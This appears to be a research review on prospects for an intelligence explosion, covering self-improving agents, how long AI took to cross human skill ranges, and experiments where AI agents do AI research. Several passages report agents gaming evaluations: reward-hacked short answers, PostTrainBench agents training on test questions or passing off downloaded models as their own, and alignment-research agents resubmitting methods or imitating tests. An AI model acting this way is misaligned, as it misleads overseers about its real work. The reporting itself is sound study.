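In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people still controlled the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite this procedure too. Their system gained about as much at coding as the earlier one, although nobody had designed it for coding, and did better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The agents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. An improvement procedure developed on reviewing papers and designing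 robot rewards also produced better agents for grading Olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the procedure rather than the agents' skill at the earlier tasks, so the system had learned something general about making improvements. Gains from one run could also carry over into another. The researchers say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement, because the language models were frozen and people had fixed the tasks and tests.

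*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because an agent with a high score may still produce poor descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Like the earlier systems, both change the code around a model, so the same limit applies.

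### What a machine can score

All these systems have variation, inheritance and selection, but their mutations come from models trained on a great deal of human writing about programming. In nature, a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how far blind evolution could get on a computer. They better support Yudkowsky's view that intelligence speeds up a search, since a few thousand informed edits to a program can now achieve what random edits almost certainly never would.

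This works only if a machine can score the guesses. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need experiments by hand, which excludes much of biology and engineering. Even in mathematics, writing a good scoring function can take most of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A model can also exploit a badly designed score. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes taught it to reply with a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy didn't do this in their runs, although it was also optimising for length rather than sense.

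An intelligence explosion would require better AI researchers, and evaluating them is slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine could test 80 agents in two weeks because each took only about eight hours to build and test, and two ran at once. If every candidate were a new leading model that took three months to train, testing 80 of them, two at a time, would take ten years. Companies can try ideas on small models first, which is much faster, but what helps a small model may not help a large one.

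## How long machines have taken to pass from human to superhuman skill

Even if each improvement to an AI system takes months to test, AI might need only a few of them to go from an average person's level to well beyond the best person's. That depends on how much a machine must improve to cross the range of human ability. The online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that the width of this range matters for safety because it determines how much time people would have between AI that could change the economy and AI that could threaten human survival.

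### A tiny gap or a wide one

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He places the "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the low end of a long scale, a little past the mouse and the chimpanzee, and complains that people picture the two at opposite ends. The two have brains with the same parts, and any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those between either of them and a chimpanzee.

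CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, quotes a TED talk in which Bostrom imagined years of hard work to build AI as capable as a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot. AI would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

But even if two brains differ only slightly, machines may still take a long time to get from matching one to matching the other. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book (Davis, 2014). He agreed that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a human and a mouse. However, scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because exceptional minds are rare. The objection is weaker now that engineers train AI on examples, which doesn't require a theory of genius.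 But examples of exceptional work are also rarer than examples of ordinary work.

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that brains of similar design can differ widely in ability, just as bodies can. Runners' bodies share nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Some of the variation in intelligence may come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Even a brain-dead person can have much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, and nobody would conclude that an AI at the brain-dead person's level was close to the healthy person's.

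AI Impacts adds that people would vary in ability no matter how hard intelligence was to improve, so the variation alone is weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. The history of particular skills is more direct evidence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they beat the world champion.

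### The record by task

AI Impacts later estimated these times for several tasks:

| Task | AI at beginner level | AI at or above top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | About 20 years |
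| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 (already just below expert level) | 2016 | 20 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. It starts with a 1957 program whose Elo rating was about 800, typical of a beginner, though the records from that period are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore chose 2006 as the end date, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

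On these figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but the pace doesn't seem to have changed much at human level. Chess shows what happens without recursive self-improvement. A program that plays better chess can't write its successor, so there was little reason for the pace to change.

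The answer also depends on the skill level from which the time is measured. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts more than 30 years from beginner level to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to get from below the level of children to world champion, but six months to get from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol. The later part of this range matters more for an intelligence explosion, because human-level AI, as defined here, already matches a skilled AI researcher and so would start near the top of the human range.

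That last stretch can be slow too. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists who look for damage in photographs of the eye. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% of cases, more than the specialists' average of 82%, but it gave a false alarm for about 17% of healthy eyes, compared with 5% for the specialists. The first program to match the specialists on both measures came from Google in 2016. Johnson describes the gap as around ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart.

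Photograph classification fits Bostrom's account best. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that AI took over 14 years to reach an untrained person's level and only three more to pass a trained person. The human baselines are weak, however, because the lower one came from five people, including the researchers, and the upper one from a single practised volunteer with an error rate of 5.1%. Even so, the contrast with chess makes sense. Almost everyone learns to recognise a dog in early childhood, while chess takes years of study and people differ widely in how well they play. AI research is probably more like chess in this respect.

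Two of the end dates are also doubtful. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes as its end date a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who had placed about 13th in that year's championship series. Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, and Korzekwa mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 because Marion Tinsley, who was ill, withdrew after six draws. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) says only that Chinook was close to Tinsley's level.

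The table probably makes the move from human to superhuman skill look faster than it usually is, because it leaves out tasks where machines still haven't caught up. On the other hand, much of the work on chess and draughts was done on computers that were extremely slow by today's standards, which may have made progress in those games slower than it would be now.

### AlphaZero's four hours

In 2017 a single program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, passed through the whole range of human skill in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within hours, without learning from any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

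AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that look promising to the network and that it hasn't yet tried often. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first impression, and its findings become a second set of probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce

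(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its first impressions move closer to what the search found. The next search then starts from better first impressions and can find stronger moves still.

AlphaZero began by playing at random. After four hours it was better at chess than Stockfish, a leading program already far stronger than any human. It passed the best shogi program in under two hours, and in eight hours it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

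This was possible because a program needs only the rules of chess to simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. DeepMind could therefore run 5,000 specialised chips at once to generate games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games played in those four hours at about 20 million, which would take a person playing ten a day almost 5,500 years. In AI research, the equivalent of a game is an experiment, which can take months and may give a misleading result.

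The four hours also aren't directly comparable with the 49 years in the table. The four hours cover only the training of a finished method, while the 49 years include the time people spent finding methods. AlphaZero followed six decades of work on computer chess and two earlier DeepMind systems for Go. It improved its play but never changed its learning procedure, which people had designed. It shows how fast a machine can cross the human range once somebody has the right method and an easy way for the machine to practise.

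### Mathematics and puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI systems have improved very quickly on tests designed to be hard for them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50. But even if half of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 10%, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

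This crossing took 14 months and covered only the part of the human range near the top, because an average person would score close to zero.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to ordinary human ability. Its puzzle games have no stated rules or goal. People can solve them, but the best AI score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. By 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra had reached 62.7% in a run that cost about $26,000.

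That score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages its memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. About five weeks earlier, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described a similar effect in an older model after a change let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, though a system's memory is arguably part of its ability. Results have kept improving, and in December *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special harness and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition.

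Scores like these can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Suppose a high jumper improves by five centimetres a year and is tested on ten bars set between 1.90 and 2.00 metres. After many years of scoring zero, the jumper will go on to clear all ten bars within about two years. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen much more evenly than either of these scores.

A scale's upper limit can also hide progress. Freedom to Tinker (2018) describes a common pattern in which AI's error rate falls exponentially and drops below a constant human rate. If people get 5% of answers wrong and AI's error rate halves each year, AI is 2.5 percentage points ahead one year after matching them and 3.75 points ahead after two, but never more than 5 points ahead. A score near 100% therefore can't show whether a system is slightly or vastly better than the best mathematicians.

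People also led most of the research behind these gains, and companies were using increasing computing power. The results show that AI can now cross some stretches of the human range in about a year without an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times may be a poor guide if AI starts to drive its own improvement, because progress could then be much faster.

### Hands, and general intelligence

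Robots have improved much more slowly at handling objects. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. That estimate is now old, and robots have improved since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The system still failed once in every 25 attempts, and it was doing one kind of job in a controlled setting.

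The time practice takes is one likely reason for the difference. If each attempt to pick something up took ten seconds, 20 million attempts would take a robot arm more than six years. Simulators can help, but they don't reproduce friction, soft materials and clutter as exactly as a program reproduces chess.

Success at one task can also be poor evidence of success at another. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three of AlphaZero's games but had to train a separate network for each, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, the chess network can't play Go well. Today's language models are far more general, but their abilities are still uneven. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a system useful. EconoTimes (2026) reported the earlier Astra's scores on two puzzle tests but noted that OpenAI had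 published no result for that model on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, so the scores didn't show how well it could do most jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be ranked on a single scale. If AI is far above people at some things and below them at others, there may be no single date when it passes human level, and no single length of time between human and superhuman skill. An intelligence explosion could still begin, because it requires feedback only from the skills used in AI research.

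## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

AI research requires skills ranging from speeding up code to deciding which experiments are worth running, and researchers have tested AI systems on both. One early test, RE-Bench, which METR built in 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems. A program scores each solution, so AI agents and human experts can compete under the same limits. According to METR (2026), the agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but the same pattern has appeared since, and METR has developed a measurement based on it.

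### The expenditure horizon

An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The models are tiny by current standards, but developers of much larger ones have adopted Muon, a rule for updating a network's parameters that first appeared in the contest.

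METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the most active contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The real cost could be much higher, because this figure excludes earlier research that contributors borrowed and much of their background thinking, which one of them put at 500 hours over a year.

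Each 1% improvement seemed to take about the same effort when training took three minutes as when it took a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, this would make β close to zero, meaning that ideas had not become harder to find while efficiency doubled. METR was surprised and doubts the result would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also mostly a language model's guesses about human effort, which makes it a weak guide to β for AI research as a whole.

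Six AI models then worked alone on the 78th record, a program that trains the model in about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again, because the agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 achieved one of about 1.5%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The expenditure horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

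The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying timings in its training logs, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. Some other changes were shortcuts, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target error, and would be of little use for any other target.

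The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1%, but $120 if they needed only $1,000. The small size of the gains doesn't depend on that estimate. But the 78th record already included some AI-made improvements, which may have left less for the agents to find, and METR tested only agents working without people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which might waste less of the budget.

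### Why early gains come cheaply

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money, but only up to a certain height. Let h be the share of the apples within the agent's reach, x the money spent, and r the rate at which that money finds apples, with subscripts H for humans and A for agents. Then

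share of apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose $1,000 of human work finds about a tenth of the remaining apples, while the agent picks four times as fast but can reach only 40% of the tree. After $1,000, the agent alone would have 13% of the apples and a person alone about 10%. They would be level at about $3,700, and after $10,000 the agent would have 39% and the person 63%. The agent's second $5,000 would add less than five percentage points. The best plan is to spend about $1,700 on the agent, then the rest on people.

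An agent will do very well on a program that nobody has optimised, and much worse on one that another agent has already worked on. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in early 2026 that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same note they said a month. The speedrun result of 1.5% was lower, equivalent to only about 24 hours of work at METR's rate.

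In the growth models, better AI permanently raises the pace of research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI finds improvements that the last one couldn't, makes a burst of progress and then runs out of improvements it can find. Progress becomes self-sustaining only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. That depends on how many easy improvements are left. Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are relatively few in the first and largest stage of training, where testing ideas is slow and expensive, and more in the tools and instructions around a model. The apple-picking model leaves out chip shortages and the help that AI gives to people, so it is more useful for explaining why agents stall than for predicting the overall pace of research.

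It is less clear that agents are limited to shallow ideas. In April 2026, METR published a classification of the first 77 speedrun records by how obvious each idea was. Four were credited jointly to a person and an AI system. None of those ideas was deep, but recent human records looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One of the AI systems also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

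### Work with a fixed score

Agents have done far better on another task that involves speeding up training code. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

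The apple-picking model would predict this contrast with the speedrun's 1.5%. A program that a person can make four times faster in a day must have contained many easy improvements, whereas the speedrun's contributors needed two days for each 1%. The 52-fold result shows that agents have become extremely good at finding such improvements, which is useful wherever a company has code that nobody has had time to optimise. It doesn't mean that AI research as a whole could run 52 times faster. The human comparison also stops at a fourfold gain, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the program in a week.

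*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the broader task of post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours and a single H100 chip to improve one of four small untuned models on one of seven tests. It had to find or create its own training data and write all the code. The table includes later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same rules.

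| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the untuned models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so within about a year agents went from closing 6% of the gap between the untuned models and the official versions to closing around 70%. The early gains were less impressive than they look, because showing the untuned models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%. Much of the improvement the first agents produced may have come from the models learning how to format an answer.

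Developers have the advantage of using thousands of chip-hours to train their official versions, but they need a model that is good at everything, while an agent can train one for a single test. One agent used this narrower training to get a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, on which Google's own version scored 67%. Results varied widely between runs. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work, and Rank and colleagues gave those runs the untuned model's score.

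The TrainExplorer paper reports that ordinary agents tend to stay with the first training method they try. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on GLM-5.2, changed strategy only 9.5% of the time and scored 31.7%. TrainExplorer, which uses the same model, changed strategy 37.5% of the time. It first picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component of the training at a time to see which change helped. A research process designed by people therefore made up for some of the agent's poor choices without any improvement in the underlying model.

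### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of this work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, wrote up a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. They then saw the scores, shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

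The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours writing down an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

The agents had a much easier task than the researchers, who submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from every score. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. The scoring was harsh too, because a method got zero overall if it failed to improve even one of three to five tests. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general ability scored above zero, and some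 of those ideas might have needed only a small correction. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. A good starting point may matter little when an idea can be tested with half an hour of training, because an agent can soon replace a bad idea. It would matter much more in a project where testing one idea takes months.

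Anthropic reports a similar result on a harder question, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

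Even with fixed scores, people had to check how the agents got them. Chen and colleagues threw out 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of errors that such checks would not catch. Because the results of much alignment work are hard to judge, agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and everyone would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

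### When nobody supplies the score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for chips to produce a paper on each question. It could not look up the answers because the original findings weren't public. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

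The agent completed all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On each question it proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial finding. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of its budget for model use.

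The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the authors made later, so the agent's main difficulty was acting on criticism. It mostly responded by adding caveats to its text, although it needed to redesign the study or start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly every failure recurred, which makes it less likely that the first agent's tools caused the failures.

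Ordinary peer review avoids the problem of reviewers who know the answer, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers and found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. The AI-written paper that passed review at a workshop, for example, was one of three that the AI's developers submitted.

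Anthropic has tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real work in which a researcher took a wrong turn, showed AI models everything up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time in April 2026.

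The test included only cases in which the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't mean that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says so too, and uses the test to compare models. With 129 cases, chance alone could move each figure by about eight percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model, which might prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

### People working with AI

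Most AI research today involves people and AI working together, which could go better or worse than either working alone. The best controlled evidence is about programming. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but they believed that AI had made them faster.

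METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It reported in February 2026 that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. *METR’s developer productivity research*, a blog post about the update, explains that some developers would no longer work without AI, so they couldn't serve as a comparison. If the people and tasks that benefit most drop out, the experiment underestimates the benefit. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much more.

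Surveys give much higher figures, about a twofold gain in one of METR's and fourfold in one at Anthropic. One reason to discount them is that participants in the trial misjudged the effect of AI even on their own tasks. Another is that survey respondents may have only part of their work in mind. If coding takes up half of a job, a fourfold gain at coding makes the whole job only 1.6 times faster.

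Some of the difference may be real, though. The surveys cover later and better models than the 2025 trial, and AI company staff may have more practice with them. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that Anthropic's staff now merge so much more code that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have at least doubled the staff's productivity. This inference still needs to be tested in an experiment.

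### Is the gap closing?

Agents have done best where they could try something, see a score soon afterwards and try again, and worst where they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Quick scores help only if the agent is able to find improvements, as the speedrun shows. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

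Anthropic thinks the gap is narrowing. It points to the next-step test and to other skills that AI once lacked and later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that good judgement matters less than people suppose, because large breakthroughs are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions and left the rest to AI, each person could direct far more research. The results from the automated alignment researchers fit this view, since the agents did as well without human direction as with it when tests were quick.

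On the other reading, agents are improving mainly at work that a program can score, and no program can easily score whether a research project was worth spending six days on. If so, PostTrainBench scores could keep rising while agents kept writing papers that experts reject. That would resemble the temporary spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

There is strong evidence that AI systems are improving rapidly on scored tasks, but little evidence either way about their judgement. Anthropic's test uses hand-picked moments, and the failed papers show how agents performed in mid-2026 but not whether they were getting better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If the original authors started to accept some of the results, that would be better evidence of improving judgement than another higher benchmark score.

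## What research records and laboratory data show

Tests of AI agents show how much research a machine can do. Whether that speeds up AI depends on how much progress the extra research produces, and the longest records of this come from human research.

### Chips and the price of steady progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared how fast several technologies improved with how much research went into them. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If a technology improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps rising, each researcher is contributing less.

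Computer chips are the best-known case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, or about 7% a year.

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return to research effort, r, of about 5 for chips. That is far above the threshold of 1, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. If denser chips had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's method gives an r of only about a third, so the same kind of feedback loop would fade.

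However, the figure for chips is too high to use here. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure covers all research spending, including equipment. If only the number of researchers grows, r is lower.

Bloom's cases are also limited to those with usable records. His team wanted to include the falling price of light, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to add up the relevant research. The research behind AI progress is hard to add up for the same reason.

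### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied Jones's equation to software. The chess program Stockfish has unusually good records, because its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024 and its ratings show how much less computing time each version needed to match an earlier one. They estimated an r of about 0.83 for Stockfish, so if it had been improving itself, its progress would have slowed. Their results for other kinds of software were mostly higher, and *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value. Eth and Davidson based their case for an acceleration on evidence of this kind.

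The most recent estimates are for AI itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest value, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in them might either accelerate or fade.

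These intervals cover only uncertainty within the model. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. For output, they had only one average rate per field, such as a threefold gain in efficiency each year, so they had to assume that progress was constant. With so little data, the method can't estimate λ and β well individually, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

The paper counts also miss ideas that cross between fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that work out, and adding every vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language.

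A measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure does. Effort and efficiency have both grown fairly smoothly, so the records contain few episodes in which one changed sharply and the other had a chance to respond.

### Who gets the credit

AI companies have added computing power even faster than staff, and researchers use it for experiments. An estimate that leaves out the added computing power overstates how much the researchers contributed to progress.

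Ho and Whitfill's second method uses data on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year (2.3-fold), its computing at 1.3 (3.7-fold), and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). If researchers get all the credit for the efficiency gains, r is efficiency growth divided by staff growth, 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3.

Now suppose that computing makes up two-thirds of the research budget and that each input matters in proportion to its cost. Research effort then grew at

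2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15,

and r falls to about 0.96. An explosion driven by software alone would add automated researchers but hardly any chips, so only the one-third of research effort that comes from labour would grow. That leaves an effective return of about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their estimates from paper counts, which brings the central values down from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

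This correction is large enough to make progress likely to slow rather than accelerate. The two-thirds figure is a guess based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. Ho and Whitfill give a range of 59% to 75%.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates ignore progress made after the first stage of training. Like Tadepalli, they also say that better researchers may contribute more than extra ones. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to know whether they cancel the correction for computing.

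### Can researchers replace experiments?

The factor of three is based on an assumption of moderate substitution between labour and computing. It is too harsh if clever researchers can get by with few experiments, and too lenient if every idea needs a large test.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies once AI can do all the labour and the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation of Jones's equation:

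| Labour and experiments | σ | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| In between | 1 | Labour's share × λ is greater than β |
| Complements | Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion on their own.

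They then estimated σ using 27 company-years of records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. For each 1% fall in its relative price, the companies' computing per employee rose by about 2.6%, which suggests that computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

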